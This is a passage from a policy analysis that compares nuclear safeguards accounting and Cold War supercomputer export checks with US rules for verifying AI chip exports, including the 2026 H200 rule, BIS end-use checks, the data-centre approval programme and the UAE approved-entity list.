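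Uranium from different mines mixes in the first processing plant, and after that nobody can pick out the Australian atoms. DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports* explains that the industry deals with this through two conventions, equivalence and proportionality. Under equivalence, if a plant mixes 100 tonnes of Australian uranium with 300 tonnes from elsewhere, 100 tonnes of the mixture carry the Australian obligations, and it does not matter which 100. Proportionality applies when the material changes, so if a quarter of the uranium in a reactor's fuel carries Australian obligations, a quarter of the plutonium that forms in it does too.

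Equivalence also lets companies move obligations without moving uranium. Suppose a company holds 50 tonnes of Australian-obligated natural uranium in Canada but needs it in France, where another company holds 50 tonnes in the same chemical form with no Australian obligation. The companies can exchange the batches on paper instead of shipping both across the Atlantic. The Australian obligations then move from the batch in Canada to the batch in France. Australia still has 50 tonnes on its books, in a country covered by one of its agreements. The batches have to match in quality as well as weight, or a company could free enriched uranium from its obligations by transferring them to natural uranium.

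A swap like this is harmless because one tonne of natural uranium is as useful to a bomb-maker as any other. Allowing such swaps for chips would lose the advantage of serial numbers. Swaps might suit rented compute better, because an hour on one H100 is worth as much as an hour on another.

At the end of 2023 Australia was accounting for about 238,700 tonnes of obligated material, all of it abroad and 63 per cent of it depleted uranium, the residue of enrichment. ASNO's table lists 11.1 tonnes of separated plutonium, the form of most concern for weapons, but this is probably a misprint for 1.1, because only the smaller figure makes the categories add up to the total. ASNO calls the reporting labour-intensive. In 2023 it began working with several partners on a common template, which it hopes to automate to reduce human error.

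Australia's figures rest mainly on yearly reports from its partners, so they show what other governments say they hold. A broken seal is more direct evidence, but Australia still depended on another country's regulator to establish what had happened when one was found in March 2024. A driver carrying concentrate abroad had returned from a break to find the seal broken and the container door open. ASNO worked with the local regulator and received assurance that nothing was missing.

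### The audit of American material abroad

The United States has sold far more dangerous material than Australia, and for decades it kept poorer accounts. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the government could trace nuclear material exported under its 27 cooperation agreements. American obligations cover the exported material and any plutonium that foreign operators produce with American fuel or in American reactors. A supplier of AI chips could claim similar rights over the model weights that customers train on them.

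In 1992, the US Congress gave federal agencies ninety days to produce an account of exported highly enriched uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports, reported in January 1993. It had verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still abroad, or less than 7 per cent.

The rest was not necessarily missing. The commission's estimates agreed with the partner's figures in 22 cases and disagreed in six, and in eight the partner did not reply in time. Since the 22 matches covered so little uranium, the partners holding the most were presumably among the other 14. The Department of Energy later estimated that more than 10,000 kilograms was in fuel for special reactors in Germany, France and Japan. More seriously, the government promised further reconciliation in the 1993 report, and almost two decades later GAO found no sign that anyone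 had completed it.

Most of the agreements entitled the United States to ask for an inventory. It asked only five partners for one every year, and only one of them exchanged figures for individual sites. The American database recorded exports accurately, but its managers warned against using it to estimate what was still abroad, because nobody collected data on what happened to the material after export. The yearly report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which then had 27 member states, was a single page with one combined total. Unlike the United States, Australia reconciled its figures with every partner.

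The agreements gave American officials no right to inspect foreign sites. The officials visited when the host allowed it, and they checked fences, guards and alarms rather than counting the material. GAO found records of 55 visits between 1994 and 2010.

| Result of the visits, 1994–2010 | Number |
|---|---|
| Site met IAEA security guidelines | 27 |
| Site did not meet them | 21 |
| Unknown, because the team could not assess the site or records were missing | 7 |

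Officials gave priority to countries with the most dangerous material and to places with known problems, so these figures do not represent foreign sites as a whole. Follow-up was weak regardless of the true failure rate. After 13 of the 21 failures, the United States took five years or more to return. The agencies aimed to make a visit at least once every five years to each country with enough American material to fall in the IAEA's highest security category. GAO estimated that they had missed this goal for 21 countries, and found only two for which they had met it.

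American officials had the most influence when a partner country wanted something. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a partner applied for additional highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site. Officials had less influence after delivery. For nine years, one country refused offers to improve security at a research reactor. The agreements also let the United States demand its material back in some circumstances, such as after a nuclear test, but it had never used that right.

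The Departments of Energy and State and the NRC rejected most of GAO's conclusions. They called yearly reconciliation with every partner impractical and unwarranted, and pointed out that IAEA inspectors were already checking the material. The State Department said that partners had let American teams into every site they asked to see, so a right of access was unnecessary and might damage sensitive relationships. Officials also worried that partners would demand the same rights in return. Energy Department officials said that reporting to Australia site by site, for example, would require the United States to cover hundreds of its own facilities, while Australia would have to report on only a few.

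The objection about reciprocity has some merit, and GAO changed its wording to acknowledge it. The appeal to the IAEA is weaker, because the IAEA does not record which country's obligations apply to the material it inspects, and it keeps each state's figures confidential. It could know how much uranium a plant held and still be unable to tell the US government whether any of it was American.

According to GAO's later notes on its recommendations, the Energy Department completed a first inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in 2013 and had begun a similar inventory of plutonium by 2017. The agencies also adopted a formal method for choosing which sites to visit. But they did not introduce site-by-site reporting or a central database, and the State Department did not seek access rights because it thought partners would refuse them.

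GAO marked its recommendation on visits as carried out but noted that some sites had raised access problems. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015) describes a later GAO report, which found that no team had been to eleven foreign sites with more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium in over twenty years. The Energy Department cited political difficulties, including access to key sites. GAO's finding undercuts the State Department's earlier assurance, which counted only the sites that officials had asked to see.

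### How much depends on the IAEA

Argentina and Brazil seem to offer the strongest evidence that two states can manage nuclear accounting alone. When they set up their agency, neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Before Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, the two countries had agreed on common rules and opened their most sensitive plants to each other. They have kept the system going for more than thirty years, through many changes of government.

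Argentina and Brazil never tried to do without the IAEA for long. They signed the four-party agreement with the IAEA in the same month that their bilateral agreement took effect, and the bilateral system operated for only a little over two years before the four-party agreement was in force. For part of that time ABACC was still setting itself up, and the IAEA already inspected some imported plants under older agreements. The record therefore contains almost no evidence of how ABACC would perform alone.

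As an outside inspector, the IAEA also reassures other countries, which ABACC cannot easily do. Mutual inspection can reassure Argentina and Brazil about each other, but a third country might suspect that the two had agreed to overlook each other's secrets. The IAEA can also report a state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the state has broken its obligations.

Some doubt about undeclared sites remains even with both agencies at work. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional protocol, which gives it more information and wider access to look for hidden activities. Argentina and Brazil declined for decades to sign one, arguing that their existing arrangements were enough. They may be right about their own case, since neighbours with a long common border and closely connected industries probably learn a good deal about each other informally. Two states on different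 continents that trade in chips would have less of this informal knowledge.

Australia relies on the IAEA even more openly. Its normal policy limits uranium sales to NPT members that have both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to DFAT's *Australia's Uranium Export Policies*. The bilateral agreements add consent rights and bookkeeping, while IAEA inspectors do most of the physical checking. India, which is outside the NPT, is an exception. Its cooperation agreement with Australia has been in force since 2015, but the two governments did not sign the administrative arrangement needed for exports until July 2026, according to The Wire's *India, Australia Unlock Uranium Trade After 11-Year Wait*.

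Chip exporters have no equivalent of the IAEA to build on. American officials could let their own records lapse partly because they trusted the IAEA to notice if material disappeared. If a chip exporter let its records lapse, nobody else would be tracking the chips. Australia's bookkeeping is worth copying, but a chip exporter would also have to arrange the inspections that Australia leaves to others.

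ABACC is a model for those inspections only if both sides have something to inspect. Brazil admits Argentine inspectors because its own inspectors go to Argentina. A country that buys chips but makes none may well ask to visit the exporter's data centres in return. American officials were reluctant to risk such requests even from allies.

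## The record of supercomputer exports and checks after delivery

The closest precedent for checking AI chips is the US Commerce Department's visits to exported American computers, because those were also commercial products with serial numbers, and the buyers wanted to keep them. Congress ordered the visits when it began to worry about where powerful computers were going. The United States left much of the checking on its nuclear exports to the IAEA, but no such agency inspects computers. The visits followed decades of Cold War paperwork among allies.

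### Import certificates and delivery verifications

The Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, was a group of Western states that restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union and its satellites from 1949. Members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's exports (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). They relied on two documents for individual sales.

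The first was the import certificate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* sets out the American version. A US firm buying controlled goods abroad asks its own government to validate a certificate, as an assurance to the supplier's government that the goods will enter the American economy and leave it only as US export rules allow.

The second was the delivery verification, which the supplier's government could demand as proof of arrival. For US exports, the exporter must request the verification in writing with each shipment and quote the certificate's number, under the Code of Federal Regulations. For US imports, customs officers certify delivery only after the goods have reached the importer, who sends the certified form to the foreign exporter, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for the form.

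This is better evidence of arrival than the waste regimes produce, because both the buyer and a customs officer sign for the goods. The promise about re-export was also somewhat credible, since CoCom members shared the aim of keeping the goods from the Soviet bloc. But neither document covered what happened to the goods inside the importing country after delivery.

Governments simplified the procedure. In COCOM's *Coordinating Committee Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* (1959), the Americans responded to an Italian firm that wanted one certificate for all its imports of electronic measuring instruments. They already accepted such certificates, some for unlimited quantities over six months. When a certificate covered more than the first licence, officials attached an accounting sheet to the application. In each later application, the applicant had to cite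 the first one and certify that enough of the allowance remained. If the certificate covered 1,000 instruments and the first licence used 300, the sheet would show 700 left.

A ledger like this would stop a chip exporter from using the same consent twice, but it would not stop a buyer from asking for too much at the start. It also could not limit exports under unlimited certificates, which set no maximum quantity. A CoCom subcommittee wanted wider use of these certificates, but only for regular trade between firms that their governments fully trusted.

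CoCom ended in 1994, after its members could no longer agree on which destinations to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much looser. Members report sensitive transfers twice a year and refusals within sixty days, but each makes its own licensing decisions and may sell what another has refused to sell.

### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

CoCom's controls did not cover sales to non-communist countries. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries. A White House statement of June 1991, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an older measure of computing power used for the same purpose as TPP. For buyers in countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,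 the two governments required strict safeguards and promised to consult each other before each sale. The two governments also hoped to bring in European countries with new suppliers, according to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991).

Here the notice went to the other supplier instead of the importing state. If firms in two countries make nearly all the goods, such notice leaves a buyer who has been refused with few other sellers.

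A security safeguard plan set out the safeguards for a particular machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes the version in use by the late 1990s. The buyer signed the plan as a condition of the licence, and sometimes the importing country's export authorities also certified it. Under 16 licences that GAO examined, the buyer also had to get approval before transferring the machine to anyone else, and the exporter had to verify delivery and installation. Later guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security called for only a certification from most commercial buyers, but let agencies add conditions for riskier users or more powerful machines.

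In addition to a signed assurance, a state exporting a single supercomputer could require limits on who logs in, a log of every job, and supplier staff working at the site. These terms would make misuse harder, and they are affordable when one machine costs millions of dollars. A data centre with thousands of customers would need automatic records instead, and someone would have to check that the operator had not altered them.

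The arrangement weakened when the two governments disagreed about the threshold for a supercomputer. In 1993 the United States raised its threshold to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's agreement. Japan protested and raised its threshold only to 1,500, so machines between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS were controlled as supercomputers by Japan but not by the United States.

Washington later pressed Japan to relax the controls further. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, by a critic of the policy, quotes a State Department memo that proposed ending the accord unless Japan accepted a suitable level. The critic argued that foreign competition did not justify decontrol, because Japan was the only other serious producer and its controls were as strict. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that computing technology had spread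 too widely for the old measure to work. Both could be right, since the fastest machines still came from only two countries while cheaper ones were getting close to the threshold.

### The duty to visit every machine

In 1996 the United States relaxed its export rules for some fifty countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell them computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS without a licence if they judged the buyer to be civilian. Some exporters judged wrongly, and GAO (1998) reports that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the number at 16 and report that the United States demanded the machines back but, after two years of negotiation, settled for their transfer to a commercial computing centre in the same town. The United States did recover, in the same year,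 a computer that a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold to a Chinese military research institute.

Congress then changed the law so that, from February 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of each planned sale of a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Five agencies had ten days to object, and an objection from any one of them meant the sale required a licence. By March 1999 the agencies had reviewed 938 notices, cleared 828 and objected to 101, while nine were incomplete. Only 16 of the 101 sales ended in a licence. The agencies denied six, and the Commerce Department returned the other 79 applications without a decision, often because information was missing or the exporter withdrew. Some exporters substituted a machine just under 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

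The law also required a visit to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to these countries after 18 November 1997. According to a document on the Acronym Institute's site, exporters had to report details of the end user within thirty days of export, which gave officials an address to visit. Pairs of agents toured a country or region for two or three weeks at a time, and US embassy staff made other visits.

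| Exports in the first year of the duty | Computers | Visits completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, officials had completed visits to about half the machines and had planned or requested visits to most of the rest. The law set no deadline, so this was a fair start for a new programme. In China, visits had hardly begun. Chinese authorities refused access to 105 machines that had arrived before the two governments reached an arrangement in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement called for, because US rules did not yet require exporters to obtain one.

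At each site, officials noted the computer's serial number and location. They asked whether anyone had upgraded it, and who had remote access and why. They also looked for indirect signs of misuse, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial firm.

The Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable. It excluded a check that had found two computers a distributor had apparently sold to a military user, because the investigation was still open. Adding those two machines would give two suspected diversions among 106.

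Johnson (2000), a GAO official testifying to the Senate, said the visits helped to detect and deter the physical diversion of computers but, as officials usually carried them out, "do not verify computer end use". A computer used to model the weather during a visit can be used to simulate a weapon afterwards. GAO reached a similar view of checks on dual-use goods in general in *Export Controls* (2004), and found that the department had made few of them. The department had approved 26,340 licences in three years, 28 per cent of them for countries of concern.

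### How ordinary computers overtook the threshold

| Year | MTOPS | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputer, in the US–Japanese arrangement |
| 1994 | 1,500 | High-performance computer, in US rules |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Licence needed for civilian buyers in countries of concern |
| 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| 2000 | 28,000 | Licence needed for buyers in countries of concern |
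| 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |
| 2004 | 6,000–12,000 | Most new desktop computers |

The licence threshold for countries of concern rose 27-fold in six years. In 1997 Congress made visits compulsory for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, but by 2004 most new desktops had three to six times that performance. The Commerce Department told GAO in 1999 that falling prices would soon make the visits impossible, but it did not analyse when. Congress partly relented that year by letting the threshold for visits rise along with the one for notices. Even so, a Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 end-use inspections were outstanding, some for computers that no longer needed a licence.

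Buyers could also link several permitted machines to get the power of a forbidden one. By 2002 a single new Intel processor reached 6,500 MTOPS, and a common server with 32 of them reached 190,000, the level the government chose as its new threshold. GAO complained that officials were following the market without working out which military uses they needed to prevent. Old machines could still do military work after faster ones went on sale. The designers of the F-22 fighter, for example, had used a computer of 958 MTOPS.

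The problem is worse for AI chips because buyers routinely link thousands of them. An agreement that required a visit for every chip above a fixed level of performance would probably create a backlog of visits to obsolete hardware. It would be better to track each site's total computing power and set a date for reviewing which chips count. Both governments would then have to agree to raise the threshold, whereas Washington acted alone in 1993.

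### Visits in China

The June 1998 arrangement was not legally binding, but it gave American officials some access. The Commerce Department announced its hundredth end-use check in China in October 2000, a little over two years later. That count included checks on all types of controlled American goods and averaged fewer than four a month. In 2002 a department official testified that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

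In April 2004 a Chinese vice minister of commerce and an American under secretary exchanged letters on stronger inspection procedures. According to a later notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the understanding covered visits before a licence was issued as well as after delivery, and made trade in controlled goods easier. Both sides had something to gain, since China wanted the goods and US exporters needed end-user statements from its commerce ministry for certain sales. By October, according to USINFO (2004), a US government news service, the under secretary said that American teams were keeping to the schedule agreed in April, had met no resistance and had found no diversions.

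That is evidence of cooperation, but only weak evidence of compliance, because a firm that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. The Clinton administration had said that no country would accept visits without notice. Argentina and Brazil do accept them from ABACC, but each of those countries also inspects the other.

When a visit was impossible, the United States could put pressure on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2004) describes a public list, begun in June 2002, of foreign parties to past deals that the United States had been unable to check for reasons outside its control. The bureau later added parties whose existence it could not confirm. It treated a name on the list as a warning sign for exporters, so a listed firm could expect more questions and fewer willing suppliers. This is somewhat unfair if the firm's own government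 blocked the visit, but it gives the firm a reason to lobby that government for access, which an exporting state can't easily do from outside.

The United States and China were still negotiating access two decades later. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023) reports that American officials in Beijing explained what they expected from end-use checks and refused requests to relax controls on advanced technology. The talks produced a working group on enforcement but no concrete settlement.

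### The January 2026 rule on H200 chips

Until January 2026, the United States presumed that it would refuse licences to export AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The bureau can still refuse a licence, and it expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

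Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment on American soil. It may test only a sample, but it must choose the sample itself. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application, and it may have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in a press statement that the testing covers performance and security, but the rule lists only technical specifications to confirm.

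The rule also caps the total computing power of each chip model sent to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received since the model's launch. If American customers had received 400,000 units, China and Macau could receive up to 200,000. This is probably the easiest condition to verify, because the bureau can check it against the seller's records in the United States.

Most of the remaining conditions depend on what the buyer tells the seller. The applicant must describe how the data centre screens its customers and protects its premises. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries, and confirm that no military user will have access. A data centre that rents out the chips needs the bureau's consent to pass on model weights trained on them to users not named in the licence.

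The strongest evidence therefore dates from before the chips leave, and it shows only that they left as declared. The bureau promises to confirm the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not require a visit after delivery. In 1997, Congress required such a visit for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped to China or another country of concern.

The new policy did not guarantee any sales. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, a brief report from the day the bureau posted the rule, that Sacks, a Trump administration official, claimed China was "rejecting" the H200. His claim concerns demand that January, not later deliveries. Nobody can learn much from the rule about whether the buyers' certifications are true until the chips arrive in some number.

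### How many checks the bureau can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of all the checks, which covered every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to chips.

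The Bureau of Industry and Security has had trouble keeping track of exports after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong from the 2020 to 2024 fiscal years. In 2024 there were 174 checks and 1.79 million exports, or about one check per 10,000 exports. This ratio understates coverage, because the export total includes ordinary goods that don't warrant a check.

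The handling of the 642 checks is more worrying. The auditors found 99 of them still open in the bureau's database, including 23 that officials had never carried out. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. The bureau's guidance allows ten days for this after a good result and five after a bad one, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the bureau had failed to put a Chinese party with a bad result on its watch list, so that party could have bought more American goods without extra scrutiny.

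The database could not flag overdue checks, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors. A second audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), on controls for Russia and Belarus, found that the bureau had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and did not always follow up on bad results. The EPA similarly left manifests unread, but the bureau sometimes neglected results after paying for visits to obtain them.

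The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the defence-related part of its budget at $239 million, about twice the 2024 figure, partly to fund more enforcement overseas. The audits suggest that some of this money should pay for staff to read the reports.

Whether this capacity could cover AI chips depends on how many are at each site. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If a tenth of them crossed a border each year in consignments of 1,000, visiting every consignment would take about 2,000 checks, more than the bureau now makes after shipment for all goods combined. If the same chips went to 100 data centres with 20,000 each, four visits a year to every site would take only 400 checks, and inspectors could look for a random sample of serial numbers each time. But a buyer who intends to divert chips has good reason to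 order through small firms. If the chips were spread over sites of 200 each, inspectors would need 10,000 visits to see every site once, unless the chips could reliably report their own location.

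## Approved data centres in US export rules and the UAE arrangement

BIS could inspect AI chips more easily if they were at a few large sites that it had examined in advance. In 2024 it set up a programme for approving such data centres, which it abolished in 2026. Between those dates, it created a separate list of approved recipients for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The public evidence about the programme and the list is mostly legal text.

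### A programme for trusted operators

In October 2023 the United States extended its controls on advanced chips to more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS had seen Chinese organisations use third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

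Data centres in these countries now needed licences for their chips. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the Data Center Validated End-User programme, in force from 2 October 2024. The programme let an approved operator receive chips and most other controlled equipment without a licence for each order. BIS adapted it from an older programme for trusted companies in China and India, but excluded data centres in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

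An operator applying to BIS had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade disclosing them. It had to reveal any dealings with organisations on US blacklists and describe the security of each building that would house the chips. It had to explain who could enter or log in, and how much compute each use required. Cloud companies had to show how they would identify their tenants. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then reviewed the application.

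A company could not qualify on its own. Reviewers considered whether the host country had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, and an interested company's government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments to provide them. The preamble to the rule does not specify what the assurances had to contain, so they could have ranged from a general promise of good faith to a duty to seize diverted chips.

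If the committee agreed, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions. The conditions could include a ban on access by people working for blacklisted organisations and a limit on the computing power sold to customers from countries of concern. The operator could move chips only between its own approved locations and needed separate permission to re-export them. It also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, who would look for missing hardware and misuse of computing power.

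The operator also had to report to BIS every six months. BIS could ask for the current chip inventory, the date and recipient of each delivery, how the operator was using its computing power, and who its customers were. An inspector with these reports could compare the inventory with the chips in the racks, and the customer list with the network logs. Supercomputer inspectors in the 1990s had much less information.

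The terms still had two weaknesses. US officials would visit "as necessary", with no minimum frequency, and the operator wrote the reports that the visits were meant to check. A dishonest operator could have left a customer off the list, and US officials might never have visited to check it.

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved any data centre under the programme. The export rules were to list approved operators in a public annex, but the programme was changed after little more than three months. If BIS approved no sites, there are no reports or visits to audit, so nobody can say whether the terms would have worked.

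### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much more ambitious scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for favoured destinations and buyers. It also added a control on the weights of some advanced models.

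Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the scheme to rationing among the Allied powers in the First World War. Under the US scheme, close allies had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, each had a national allowance of computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

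An exception covered small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The exception therefore allowed each recipient about 1,700 H100s a year.

The scheme also split the data-centre programme in two. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries could seek a universal approval to build in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with 100,000 chips could have placed up to 7,000 in the UAE, and would have had to divide the other 18,000 allowed outside the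 allied group among at least three more countries.

A company from a middle-group country could apply for a national approval covering specified locations up to a specified scale. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that an approval could give one company more than six times the allowance for its entire country. The possibility of a larger allowance gave companies a strong reason to accept inspection.

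Caps make verification harder, because they apply to an operator's total, including any chips in undeclared buildings.

BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, but the text remained in the regulations until November 2026. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to weigh the risks of compliance for themselves. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to determine whether the press release announcing the change was legally a rule.

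When BIS rescinded the scheme, it also removed the Data Center Validated End-User programme. An operator that had spent months on security plans and government assurances would have had no programme to apply to. Governments that want companies to invest in compliance need a programme that will probably outlast the next election.

### How the UAE secured separate terms

In April 2024, before the general rules were settled, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose earlier dealings with Chinese technology firms had worried American officials. The two companies backed the deal with an assurance agreement on security and export controls, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

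That agreement was between companies, although governments helped to shape it. Microsoft was well placed to notice a breach because it worked with G42 and had invested in it, but the investment also gave it a reason to settle a problem quietly. Microsoft was a useful first check on G42, but a government would have been unwise to rely on it alone.

The US and UAE governments concluded a technology cooperation deal covering AI and semiconductors in May 2025. The first large approval for G42 itself came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised sales to the company of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department authorised the same quantity for Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company. It made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, which it described only in general terms.

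G42 says it protects the chips with its own compliance and monitoring system. Its chip supply depends on American officials believing this, and the rule that later removed G42's need for licences does not mention any outside test of the system.

### The list of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS changed the UAE's overall status under the export rules. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removes the country from two groups that face extra restrictions and adds it to a favoured one. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the rule widens access to licence exceptions, with conditions and separate treatment for advanced chips. On that reading, press coverage overstated the change when it described controlled military goods, satellites and computing hardware as licence-free for the UAE.

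Advanced chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities. The list has three parts. The first covers all UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. The second covers G42 (including its cloud subsidiary) and Core42, a related company. The third covers the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries.

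The government agencies and American companies may also use a broader licence exception for other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras to guard a data centre. G42 and Core42 are approved only for chips and related computing items.

Any other company can request an advisory opinion from BIS. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS must tell the applicant the decision within five days and, if it is favourable, start adding the company to the list. For the broader exception, under the rule, BIS will consider American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record.

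| | Data Center Validated End-User, 2024 | UAE list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS approves | A company's data centres at specified locations | A company or a class of government agencies |
| Who reviews it | Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | Commerce, consulting State and the national security adviser |
| Host government's part | Gives assurances to Washington | No stated part in individual approvals |
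| Visits | Operator must accept on-site reviews | No special duty in the rule |
| Reports by the recipient | Every six months, on stock, use and customers | No special duty in the rule |

The 2024 programme tied chips to a building that officials could examine, whereas the UAE list approves companies. The list has a column for addresses, but BIS left it blank for G42 and Core42. According to a note, the column only helps exporters identify a company, and listed companies may receive goods under the broader exception at any of their UAE addresses. An inspector counting G42's chips would first have to find their locations in other records.

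Distributors do not need approval either, because the test applies only to the final recipient and the end users. This leaves a gap at the stage where a shipment is probably easiest to redirect. Sellers still have to keep export records, and earlier licences or private agreements may require inspections and reports. If so, the public cannot judge those terms and other governments could not copy them.

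Approving the armed forces as a buyer is the hardest part to reconcile with independent verification. The US government normally relies on the receiving government to help investigate a suspicious buyer. Here that government is also the buyer, and it would have to give American officials access to military sites. The United States may reasonably trust a close defence partner with the chips, but that is a political judgement, and the list provides no way to check it.

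In the rule, BIS describes some supervision by its export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. BIS also praises the UAE's own export controls but acknowledges that smuggling networks might exploit the country's position as a trading hub.

### Why two approvals expire

The approvals of G42 and Core42 end automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. According to the rule's preamble, both must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply again through the ordinary procedure. The American companies on the list face no similar deadline.

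The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. Moving a headquarters would probably be easier than changing who owns the company, and the two steps would give the United States different amounts of control. The preamble also implies that a company that has become a US company need not apply again, but the note to the list ends both approvals on the date unless BIS gives notice.

An expiry date is a good idea for any list of approved facilities, because it makes officials review the file again and gives companies that want more chips a reason to keep their records in order. But in this case, whether a company can avoid a new application depends on its nationality. An audit of where the chips are and who has used them would be more informative, since an American company can also rent compute to the wrong customer.

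In the preamble, BIS also states that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor. It has not put MGX on the list, so the company's suppliers must still apply for licences, which BIS can refuse or make conditional.

Saudi Arabia has no comparable list. Humain depends on licences, and the public knows how many chips the Commerce Department authorised but little about the conditions. Those conditions may be strict, but outsiders cannot assess them. The UAE's published list identifies the recipients but imposes few visible duties on them. A public list with published minimum conditions would be better than either approach, with only security details kept confidential.

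### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS was responding to concerns that restricted chips were reaching countries such as China without authorisation. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

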